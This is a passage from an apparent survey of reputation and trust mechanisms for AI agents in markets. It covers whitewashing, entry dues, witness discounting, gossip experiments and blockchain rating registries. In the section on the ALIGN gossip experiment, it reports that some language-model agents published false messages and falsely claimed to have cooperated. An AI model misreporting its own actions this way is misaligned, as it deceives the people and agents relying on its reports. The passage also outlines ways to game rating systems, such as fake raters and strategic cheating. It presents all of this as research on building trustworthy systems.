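
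#### How much change makes a new agent

Hu and colleagues leave open how fine-grained the binding should be. An exact fingerprint changes if the operator adds even a comma to the instructions. A fingerprint that also covers the agent's memory changes after almost every job, so no configuration would ever build up a useful record. If the fingerprint leaves the memory out, an attacker can plant false memories without changing it.

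*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) draws a different boundary, separating an agent's identity (its stated properties and commitments) from its editable memory and from a versioned "body" of actions, policies and procedures. It treats the model as replaceable, which makes sense for testing whether an agent keeps to its declared character when it runs on another model. But the buyer's agent would be wrong to treat the model as irrelevant, since a cheaper one may overlook half the duplicate records.

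The buyer's agent doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole record and deleting it. Let *h* be the probability that an update has changed the supplier so much that the buyer knows no more about it than about a stranger. For the supplier at 0.93, with a default trust of 0.6, the new estimate is

*p* = (1 − *h*) × 0.93 + *h* × 0.6.

This stays above 0.8 as long as *h* is below about 0.4. Correcting a typo in the instructions probably keeps *h* well below that limit, but switching to a new model may not. The buyer's agent can estimate *h* from what happened to other suppliers after similar updates.

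The same formula also gives the length of time an unused record stays usable. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the operator makes a change of this size without disclosing it, and the buyer's agent sees no new jobs. The estimate falls to 0.81 after nine weeks and just below 0.80 after ten. After that, the buyer's agent needs either proof that the configuration is unchanged or another trial job.

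Old records can do serious damage when an agent's behavior changes. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) simulated file-sharing networks with "traitors", which build up a good reputation and then stop cooperating under the same name. A traitor could be a user who has changed plans or a thief using someone else's account. When players kept their full history, cooperation flourished until one player turned traitor after 600 rounds. Others saw how well the traitor was doing and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When players relied on recent history, cooperation stayed high.

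### Penalizing the operator

Reputation may deter an agent's operator even if it can't deter the agent. Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation as a valuable asset that gives agents an economic reason to be reliable, because damaging it limits their future earnings. Those earnings usually go to an operator, who can choose a better model or write more careful instructions. An operator who drops configurations when they lose business will improve the agents it supplies, even if none of them learns anything.

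This also weakens the reply about companies. If a company's reputation works because people lose money when it is damaged, an agent's can work the same way whenever an identifiable operator loses money.

Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services but expect it to fail in two stages. First, as chains of delegation lengthen, the person who takes the blame may understand little of what happened and have little control over it. Later, there may be no responsible person, for example when agents create other agents or keep running after their owners abandon them.

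Long delegation chains weaken deterrence less than Hu and colleagues suggest. If the supplier passes part of the job to a careless sub-agent, the buyer can still hold the supplier's operator responsible for the result, which gives the operator a reason to choose sub-agents carefully or demand deposits from them. An individual employee may be blamed unfairly, but the penalty still reaches a business that can change its practices.

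Agents without an operator are an exception, and some designers want to build them. *The Agent Economy* describes an identity system meant to let agents act independently of any human sponsor. If such an agent has to earn money to pay for its computing, buyers could still put it out of business for behaving badly. But it would have no operator to repair it, and a copy could start again under a new name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed a legal remedy, which Hu and colleagues discuss. AIs would run a new type of corporation that could own property and go to court, but humans would have to own it.

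Even an ordinary operator has little to fear if buyers can't connect its next supplier with its last one.

### What happens when names are free

Abandoning an identity with a bad reputation and returning under a new one is called *whitewashing*. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when participants can do this.

In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, a share α of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers joins.

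When nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate, even with newcomers. A player that cheats gains 1, but its next partner punishes it. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. So if players treat newcomers as well as they treat *veterans* (players with a record), nothing deters cheating.

In theory, players could sustain cooperation without mistreating newcomers by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. But one malicious player or one mistake would then end cooperation for everybody. A milder version, in which players distrust newcomers only after a round with some cheating, has a similar flaw, because in a large population someone will make a mistake in nearly every round.

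The workable solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with veterans, but veterans sometimes defect against it. If α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, veterans have to do this in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α),

or 0.947, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour does substantially better than one in which veterans take advantage of newcomers. Newcomers must, on average, do badly enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Letting veterans take advantage of them wastes the least, because half of what a newcomer loses in such a meeting goes to the veteran.

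When names are free, full cooperation is impossible, but about 95% of its value remains in this example. Hu and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the work as proof that cooperation collapses.

#### How large the dues have to be

A simpler example shows who bears the cost. Suppose an established supplier earns 1 per round by honest work and can take 2 once by cheating. If it cheats, it returns under a new name and earns nothing for two rounds. Let δ be the value it places on earning 1 in the next round compared with earning 1 now. (If the supplier cares only about whether it will still be in business, δ is the probability that it will.)

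| | Now | Next round | Round after that | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 1 | δ | δ² | the same |
| Cheat and return | 2 | 0 | 0 | the same |

Cheating gains 1 now and loses δ + δ² later. It brings no net gain if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

An honest newcomer also goes without earnings for those two rounds. Longer dues deter less patient cheats but take more from honest suppliers:

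| Rounds without earnings | Lowest δ at which cheating doesn't pay | Newcomer's loss if δ = 0.9 | Newcomer's loss if δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 41% | 83% |

The losses are shares of what the newcomer would have earned over its whole time in the market. With two rounds of dues, a supplier that expects to stay for about ten rounds (δ = 0.9) loses a fifth of its earnings, while one that expects to stay for about three (δ = 0.7) loses half. If δ is below 0.5, even permanent exclusion wouldn't deter a cheat. A seller that isn't coming back has no reason to worry about dues, which fits a finding Lei and colleagues cite from eBay, where negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the market.

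The buyer's agent already charges dues through its small trials. The earlier supplier earned 3 on each honest job and could take 12 by cheating, so the dues must cost it more than 9 to deter cheating. If its profits shrink in proportion to the size of the job, a trial at a tenth of the usual stakes earns it 0.3 instead of 3. Four such trials cost it 10.8, which is enough. But no dues would stop it from cheating for 60, because that is more than all its remaining honest work would earn.

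Friedman and Resnick consider low-stakes trials less efficient than dues that go to established members, because small jobs produce less value for everyone. In their view, new suppliers should instead do full-size jobs at a discount. But the players in their model differ only in their records. In the buyer's market, some newcomers are incompetent, and small trials limit the damage while the buyer's agent finds out which ones.

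Newcomers can also face a disadvantage that nobody imposed. In the model that Gatta and colleagues propose, a longer record attracts more business, so an agent that returns under a new name still has to wait for customers, even if the name was free. The fee for registering a name is therefore a poor measure of what an agent loses when it loses one.

### Alternatives to dues

A market can also make whitewashing less attractive in other ways:

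| Remedy | Why returning under a new name pays less | What honest newcomers give up | What the market needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The cheat has to pay again | The fee | Someone to collect it |
| Deposit | The cheat forfeits it | The use of the money | Someone to judge conduct |
| One name per person or firm | The cheat can't get a second trusted name | Some privacy | A reliable identity check |
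| Adaptive treatment of strangers | Strangers get worse treatment when recent ones behaved badly | Good treatment, after a run of bad strangers | A record of how strangers behaved |

#### Fees and deposits

An entry fee deters cheating as well as dues do, without requiring players to mistreat anyone, but the right amount is hard to set. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market in which a fee lowers a poor player's payoff by its full amount and a wealthy player's by only a hundredth of that. If players again stay for ten rounds on average, a fee of 1.1 is enough to cancel a poor player's gain of 1 from cheating, but canceling the same gain for a wealthy player takes a fee of 111. A poor player wouldn't join at that price, because it expects to earn at most 10 over its whole stay.

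Sharing the fees among participants would return the money to them on average. But those who stay only briefly wouldn't recover what they paid, and others might stay longer than they wanted just to collect their share.

A deposit is easier on honest suppliers than a fee, because they get it back. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because a fee doesn't require a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. The warrants that Lei and colleagues tested reduce the role of such an authority by leaving buyers to bring challenges, but something still has to check the goods.

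Gatta and colleagues add that large deposits raise the cost of honest work. For the supplier that could gain 60 by cheating or earn 33 over eleven honest jobs, a deposit of 27 makes honesty equally profitable if detection is certain and tying up money costs nothing. If tying it up costs 2% of the deposit per job, the deposit has to be about 34, and an honest supplier loses 7.4 of its 33 to that cost.

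#### One name per person or firm

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each person at most one of these identifiers for a particular market. People can still use ordinary names there, but others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without excluding the poor.

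The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by comparing it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and uses as a certificate.

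The rule depends on a reliable identity check, which an applicant may evade by borrowing other people's identities, or a firm by registering new companies. Whoever runs the market also has to decide how widely a name should apply. A name that covers every market for agents makes it harder to escape a record of misconduct, but it also lets observers connect activities that the owner has good reason to keep separate.

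With agents, the name should belong to the operator, since a rule of one name per agent would have no force when operators can create agents at will. An operator that runs a hundred suppliers could then have one name with a hundred records under it. (The problem of many false identities that rate one another belongs with shared registries.)

#### Treating strangers as recent strangers behaved

Feldman and colleagues wanted a remedy that required neither fees nor a central authority. A fixed policy toward strangers seemed bound to fail, because it would be too generous when most were whitewashers and too harsh when most were honest. Under their *Stranger Adaptive* policy, a player helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have recently provided divided by the number they have consumed.

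Each player stores only this ratio, *r*, and treats it as if it came from ten recent services. If *r* is 1, the player assumes strangers have provided five services and consumed five. When the next stranger consumes one, *r* becomes 5/6, or 0.83. After two more strangers each consume one, *r* is 0.60, so the player now helps strangers 60% of the time. If the next stranger provides a service, *r* recovers to 0.76.

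Feldman and colleagues tested the policy in a simulated file-sharing network. Receiving a file was worth 7 and providing one cost 1. At the start, a third of the players always helped, a third never did, and a third helped each player according to how much that player had given and taken. Players gradually switched to strategies that seemed to earn more. The players that never helped took a new name after every transaction.

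When the players that tracked conduct helped all strangers, cooperation failed completely. Refusing all strangers worked well if everyone could see everyone's history, but failed if players knew only their own dealings, because they all began by refusing one another and so never started cooperating. The adaptive policy did much better than refusal when histories were private. When histories were shared, it did about as well as refusal, except when turnover was very high.

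This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick's proof. When most strangers are honest, the adaptive policy treats them well, so a single whitewasher can still profit. If others copy it, *r* falls and whitewashing stops being profitable. The policy keeps the dues but adjusts them to the amount of cheating, so honest newcomers face higher dues if they arrive after a wave of cheats. The simulated whitewashers were also unsophisticated. A cleverer cheat could send in a few helpful strangers to raise *r* before exploiting it.

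The buyer's agent could apply the same idea by basing its default trust on the last twenty or so strangers it tried. But it has a hard threshold, so it can't reduce its trust gradually as the file-sharing players do. If the average falls below 0.8, it stops giving strangers full-size jobs. It then needs to keep offering them small trials to notice when they improve.

#### Using names and configurations together

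None of these remedies detects a change of model behind an unchanged name, and configuration binding can make whitewashing easier. If every change of configuration erased an agent's record, the supplier with a score of 0.17 could add a comma to its instructions and be scored as an unknown agent, at 0.6.

A design like Binding Agent ID identifies both an agent's configuration and its operator, so the buyer's agent can keep a separate record for each. After a configuration change, good results should count for less, since the new version may lack whatever produced them. Bad results should stay with the operator until new evidence outweighs them. Otherwise, the operator, who chooses when to make a change, could use one to escape a bad record, and a supplier that has just botched nine jobs has the strongest reason to do so.

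## Weighing what other agents report

A buyer's agent that has never used a supplier may be able to learn about it from the agents of buyers who have. But it then has to judge these witnesses as well as the supplier.

### What a witness believes and what it passes on

In *Reputation for Complex Societies*, Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) distinguish an agent's *image* of a target from the target's *reputation*. An image is the agent's own evaluation, such as "this supplier did good work for me". Reputation concerns what others believe, as in "people say this supplier does good work". An agent can know a reputation and repeat it without sharing the evaluation. (This sense of "image" has little to do with the scores in image scoring.)

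Agents pass on reputation more freely than image because doing so carries less responsibility. A witness that repeats what others say doesn't vouch that it's true. It may even repeat gossip it thinks is false, because sharing gossip makes it look like a member of the group.

This looseness can help information circulate. Giardini and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation by Pinyol and others in which agents shared only their own evaluations, and information soon stopped circulating. In another simulation, Sim-Norm, agents searched a grid for food and could attack others that were eating. Some followed a norm against attacking agents that were eating their own food, while cheats ignored it. Norm-followers gained no significant advantage from remembering who had cheated them, but when they also told one another, they did about as well as an equal number of cheats.

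A witness's report of what "people say" is hard for the buyer's agent to use, because the agent doesn't know how many jobs the report is based on. The agent should ask what the witness itself saw.

### Discounting a report

Suppose a witness says the supplier did 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones. If the buyer's agent has no evidence of its own and believes the witness completely, it can put these counts into the beta rule and get 9/12, or 0.75. If it has doubts, it can multiply both counts by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.25, the report counts as 2 good jobs and 0.5 bad ones, and the estimate falls to 3/4.5, or 0.667.

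| Weight given to the witness | Report of 8 good, 2 bad | Report of 2 good, 8 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Discounting moves the estimate towards the one the observer would have had without the report, so it weakens criticism as well as praise.

This method has a serious flaw, because the witness chooses the counts. A liar could claim 4,000 good jobs, which at a weight of 0.25 would still count as 1,000 and give an estimate of 0.999. The observer therefore also needs to limit how much any one report can add.

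#### Learning the weight

TRAVOS, the trust model mentioned earlier for its measure of confidence, learns a witness's weight by comparing its past reports with what happened next. It works as follows:

1. The observer divides the scale from 0 to 1 into, say, five equal ranges and finds the one that contains the reported estimate. A report of 0.75 belongs in the range from 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It looks up earlier occasions on which this witness gave a report in that range and the observer then dealt with the target itself.
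3. It works out a beta distribution from the outcomes of those dealings.
4. The weight is the probability that this distribution gives to the range.

If seven of ten such dealings went well, the witness gets a weight of 0.54. If only two did, the weight is less than 0.01. A witness with no past reports gets 0.2, because each range covers a fifth of the scale.

TRAVOS also solves the problem of inflated counts by using the weight to move both the reported estimate and its precision towards those of an observer with no information. At a weight of 0.25, the claim of 4,000 good jobs counts as only about 1.5 good jobs and 0.5 bad ones.

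The method is better at checking praise than criticism, because an observer that refuses every supplier a witness criticizes never sees how those suppliers would have done. The witness could falsely criticize good suppliers for years without the observer trusting its reports any less.

A witness can also report honestly on many unimportant suppliers and then lie about one that matters, just as a strategic supplier can do forty small jobs well and then cheat on a large one.

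### Keeping doubt separate from distrust

An estimate of 0.5 may mean that the observer knows nothing or that half the jobs failed. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) uses *belief functions* to distinguish these cases. Each witness divides a total of 1 into support for the claim that the target is trustworthy, support for the opposite claim, and an uncommitted remainder.

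An agent divides a total of 1 among support for trust, support for distrust, and an uncommitted part, based on the quality of the target's most recent responses (up to ten in the experiments). The share of good responses supports trust, the share of bad ones supports distrust, and the share in between stays uncommitted. For a complete newcomer, the full 1 is uncommitted. The agent trusts the target if support for trust exceeds support for distrust by a chosen margin.

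Yu and Singh combine testimonies with a formula called Dempster's rule. In their example, one witness assigns 0.8 to trust and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while another assigns 0.9 to trust and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The rule multiplies the two uncommitted amounts, which leaves 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, uncommitted and raises support for trust to 0.98.

If the second witness had instead put its 0.9 on distrust, the conflict between the two testimonies would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Dempster's rule discards this part and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives 0.29 for trust, 0.64 for distrust and 0.07 uncommitted.

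If each witness graded ten responses, 17 of the 20 were good, a success rate of 85%. The combined figure of 0.98 is higher because the rule treats the testimonies as two separate arguments for a single yes-or-no claim, so the buyer's agent shouldn't read it as a success rate. In the tax-filing case, where the threshold is 0.95, an agent that made this mistake would delegate when it shouldn't.

Yu and Singh's agents find witnesses by asking their neighbours, which either answer or refer them to another agent, in a chain of up to six referrals. An agent asks only if it has had no dealings of its own with the target. Giardini and colleagues criticize an earlier model by Yu and Singh for not combining an agent's own experience with witnesses' reports, since the agent may then be slow to react when a reliable partner suddenly starts cheating. The beta rule doesn't have this problem, because the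 buyer's agent can add discounted reports to its own counts.

### How many witnesses to ask

An observer that knows nothing about individual witnesses can still protect itself by asking several. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, worked out how many it should ask. In their model, the observer asks randomly selected agents about service providers, some good and some bad, before choosing one. Liars always say the opposite of what they believe. The observer knows roughly how many agents are liars, but not which ones.

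If *m* of *N* agents are liars and the observer asks *n* of them, the probability that exactly *i* are truthful is

C(*N* − *m*, *i*) × C(*m*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. Adding this up for every *i* greater than *n*/2 gives the probability that truthful agents are in the majority. The observer asks the smallest number of agents for which this probability is high enough. For a population of 40 and a required probability of 95%, the formula gives these numbers:

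| Liars among 40 agents | Witnesses to ask |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 11 |
| 16 | 25 |

In Sen and Sajja's simulation with 40 agents and the same 95% requirement, performance held steady with up to about 16 liars and then declined. It was also worse when agents underestimated the number of liars. For example, an observer that expects 8 liars asks five witnesses, but if there are 16, truthful witnesses are the majority only 69% of the time.

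The formula assumes that the observer picks its witnesses at random. It gives no protection if the supplier chooses them or if one party controls many of the identities.

### Witnesses that repeat one another

Honest witnesses make mistakes too. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right more often than any one of them:

| Witnesses | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if all repeat one source |
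|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.70 |

Repeated reports also distort counts. Say one buyer has had 5 good jobs and 1 bad one from the supplier, for an estimate of 0.75. Three other agents have heard about these jobs and report them as if they were their own. The buyer's agent now counts 20 good jobs and 4 bad ones, though it still has evidence of only six jobs. Its estimate therefore rises to 0.81, and it delegates.

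Yu and Singh prevent this by letting agents pass on only what they learned from their own dealings. Dempster's rule requires this restriction because the rule is valid only for separate bodies of evidence. But the same restriction stopped information from circulating in the simulation by Pinyol and others. Agents could avoid both problems by passing on hearsay with its source. If three agents all report that buyer X had five good jobs and one bad one, the agent receiving these reports can count X's jobs just once.

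#### Witnesses that run the same model

Witnesses that run on the same language model may share its weaknesses, as copies of a supplier do, even if each has checked the work separately. Suppose five such witnesses are each right with a probability of 0.7. Half the time the shared model determines their verdict, so they are all right or all wrong together, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The majority is then right with a probability of 0.77, which is lower than the 0.784 for three fully independent witnesses. Adding more copies helps only a little, since it can never raise the probability above 0.85. The buyer's agent should therefore ask which model each witness runs on, and prefer a few witnesses on different models to many on the same one.

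### How many partners have to know

A report can also deter bad conduct, but only if it reaches the agents that the target will deal with next. The condition given earlier for image scoring was *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation.

To see where it comes from, imagine a population in which everyone helps, except when they know that the recipient never helps others. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player that helps earns *b* − *c*. A player that never helps pays nothing and receives *b* only when the donor doesn't know about it, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping pays better if

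*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If a donor gives up 1 unit to help and the recipient gains 5, one donor in five needs to know the recipient's reputation, but if the recipient gains only 1.25, four in five do.

Discounting reports can make selfishness the better strategy. Suppose helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so that *q* has to exceed 0.33 to sustain cooperation. If reports about a selfish player reach 60% of donors but only half of these believe them, the effective *q* is 0.3. Caution protects each observer from liars, but if everyone is cautious, true reports deter selfishness less.

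False accusations also weaken deterrence. If donors wrongly refuse a helpful player with probability *e*, that player earns only (1 − *e*)*b* − *c*, and the condition becomes *q* − *e* > *c*/*b*.

### When observers disagree

The condition assumes that donors who know a reputation agree about it, but one misread action can make them disagree about more than one agent. Suppose B is a cheat. Agent X knows this, but agent Y has misread B's last action and thinks B is honest. When agent A refuses to help B, X considers the refusal justified, but Y thinks badly of A and refuses to help it. X still thinks well of A, so it thinks badly of Y for refusing.

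In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight, the rules that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same information. In their simulations, each player instead formed its own opinions and occasionally misperceived an action. Most of the eight rules were no longer stable under these conditions. Even when one became established, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

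Designers still have reasons to keep judgments private. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each language-model agent its own Bayesian estimate of its peers' reliability, because an attacker who took over a central controller could bring down the whole system. But separate estimates can diverge unless the agents compare them.

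### An experiment with public gossip

Agents can compare opinions by publishing them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether this is enough to make selfish language-model agents cooperate. They named their system ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

Nine agents played a 36-round donation game in which helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each agent was the donor four times, and each pair met only once, so no recipient could return its donor's help. The prompts included an instruction to maximize one's own long-term payoff but no instruction to cooperate.

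Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. When gossip was switched on, the recipient published a short message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The messages went into a permanent log that all agents could read, and donors knew this before they chose.

#### What theory predicts

Zhu and colleagues prove that rational, selfish agents always defect without gossip, because nobody else learns what a donor did. With gossip, cooperation is possible if the game has no known end and agents care enough about the future. A donor that helps loses *c* points now and can expect *b* points in the next round, when it is a recipient. If a point in the next round is worth γ times as much as a point now, helping is worthwhile when γ is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in this game. The experiment set γ at 0.99.

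Universal defection is still an equilibrium, as in the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, because a good reputation brings an agent no benefit if donors ignore the log.

If agents know which round is the last, defection is the only equilibrium. No agent has a reason to help in the last round, so an agent gains nothing by protecting its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

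#### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, running each condition five times. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which donors helped.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0/1 signals, no agreed meaning | 0/1 signals, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
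| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, in most cases from zero to a large majority of rounds. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough because their behavior varied widely between runs.

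The first four models, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, almost never helped when they knew which round was last, so they weren't just being polite because others were watching. GPT-4o Mini almost always cooperated when there was gossip, even when it had no strategic reason to.

Changing γ produced similar results. At 0.1, where helping isn't worthwhile, DeepSeek with reasoning never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, they helped 80% and 97% of the time. But Kimi, also a reasoning model, helped in about half the rounds even at 0.1.

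Zhu and colleagues also tried a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the case of the buyer's agent. High-quality goods cost sellers more to make, and buyers could place an expensive custom order or a cheap standard one, or decline. When buyers published reviews, DeepSeek with reasoning raised its share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% and its share of custom orders from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o Mini hardly changed. With reviews, its sellers made high-quality goods 13% of the time, and its buyers placed no custom orders.

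#### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never published anything. The others helped it less and less as negative messages about it accumulated.

A harder test used two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing the messages with their own experience. Constant defection also hurt the liars, because every agent they refused could publish a truthful complaint. Liars that treated most partners well and cheated only a few would be harder to expose.

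Some ordinary agents also published false messages without being told to lie. Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected, and Qwen accused a donor of defecting when the donor had just helped.

In a further test, donors could publish their own account of what they had done. DeepSeek with reasoning still helped every time and always told the truth. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for LLaMA, from 73% to 22% for Kimi, and from 69% to 0% for Qwen, and all three often claimed to have helped when they hadn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models, but for these three, letting donors report on themselves removed most or all of the benefit.

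In the theory, witnesses have only a weak reason to be honest. The proof assumes that a recipient's future payoff doesn't depend on what it publishes, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Real witnesses may gain by lying. For example, a buyer that has found an excellent supplier might criticize it in public to keep other buyers from taking up the supplier's time.

#### Messages or single digits

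To test whether the wording of messages mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a 0 or a 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, average cooperation across the eight models fell from 86% to 43%. An o4-mini donor defected on the grounds that nobody had established how others would read the signal.

Telling agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning brought the average back up to 77%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace open-ended messages, because four models still cooperated less than with full gossip. But none of those four drops is much larger than its standard error. The results are much better evidence that agents need a shared code than that they need whole sentences.

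Words already have shared meanings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned from human writing what praise and criticism imply, and how people usually treat someone with a bad reputation. This could also explain why the models reached the cooperative equilibrium even though defection was equally stable.

### Gossip among agents that choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, an earlier system whose agents, unlike ALIGN's, choose whom to meet and whether to report. After each meeting, an agent writes down an evaluation of its partner with a score between −1 and 1, and updates a similar record of how it thinks others see it. If it has a strong opinion of the meeting, it can tell others. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact.

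Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game, and a task in which agents volunteered to share resources. In all three, cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and lasted with it. Cooperative agents formed close clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

The two systems make different assumptions:

| | ALIGN | RepuNet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' aims | Own long-term payoff | Depend on a written character |
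| Partners | Random, never the same one twice | Agents keep or drop contacts |
| Who reports | The recipient, after every donation | Any agent that chooses to |
| Who hears | Everyone, through a permanent log | The agents that receive the gossip |

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes altruistic agents from the start, so it can't show that reputation makes selfish agents cooperate. RepuNet's agents can also meet again and drop partners that treat them badly, which would support some cooperation even without gossip. However, Ren and colleagues found that removing any one component reduced cooperation. ALIGN isolates the effect of reports better, but it never lets partners meet again, whereas a buyer in a market can usually return to a supplier it likes.

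Agents in RepuNet gossip voluntarily, and Ren and colleagues found that they preferred to share positive gossip, whereas people tend to prefer negative gossip. This preference can bias a count of reports. Suppose witnesses report 80% of good jobs but only 30% of bad ones. A supplier that succeeds 70% of the time then appears to succeed 86% of the time, which is above the buyer's threshold of 0.8. Discounting each witness for dishonesty wouldn't correct this, because every report is true. The buyer's agent would have to ask each witness for all its dealings with the supplier, including those it hadn't reported.

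## Keeping and reading a shared registry

Asking each witness for its full history takes many messages, and the buyer's agent has to find the witnesses first. A shared registry collects their ratings in one place. Its designer has to decide who may rate, what proof raters must give that they dealt with the agent, whether every observer sees the same score, and what to display for an agent that nobody has rated.

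### Letting anyone rate

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a second run of the same job. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026. An identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a good record can pass to a new owner.

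In an early draft by Ethereum, a supplier that accepted a job also authorized the client to rate it. The contracts now in use let any account rate any agent, except one that the account owns or operates. Raters can attach proof of payment, but the contracts neither require it nor check it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured the results on three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
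|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as possible false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

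Registrations have since grown, reaching more than 550,000 across blockchain-based agent markets by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). But most of the earlier registrations were placeholders, so the total is a poor guide to how many agents are at work.

The ratings also lack a common scale. Some raters used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. On Base, 730 entries above 100 recorded revenue. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, and one rater can change it to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single additional rating of about −155,000 would have lowered the average to 0.

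Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 helps, but not enough. To raise *n* ratings with an average of *m* to a target of *T*, an attacker needs

*n* × (*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*)

new ratings of 100, rounded up. A supplier with two ratings that average 85 needs one more to reach 90. With forty such ratings it needs twenty more, which cost about five cents on Base. Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half of all the ratings, but at these prices that is still cheap.

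The study looked for false identities by tracing the first money each rater's account received and flagging raters who shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, since one platform may fund accounts for many users. But the largest groups of flagged raters also went from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

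ERC-8004 provides a partial defence by requiring a reader who asks the contract for an average to name the raters to include. But the buyer's agent would then have to know which raters to trust, and it consulted the registry because it didn't know whom to trust.

### One score for everyone

EigenTrust deals with this by giving more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it to give each participant in a file-sharing network a single score that everyone sees (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

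Take three agents, A, B and C. Each subtracts its bad dealings with a partner from its good ones and counts a negative result as 0. It then divides the results by their total, so that nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings:

| Rater | Good minus bad dealings | Shares after division |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 with B, 1 with C | B 0.75, C 0.25 |
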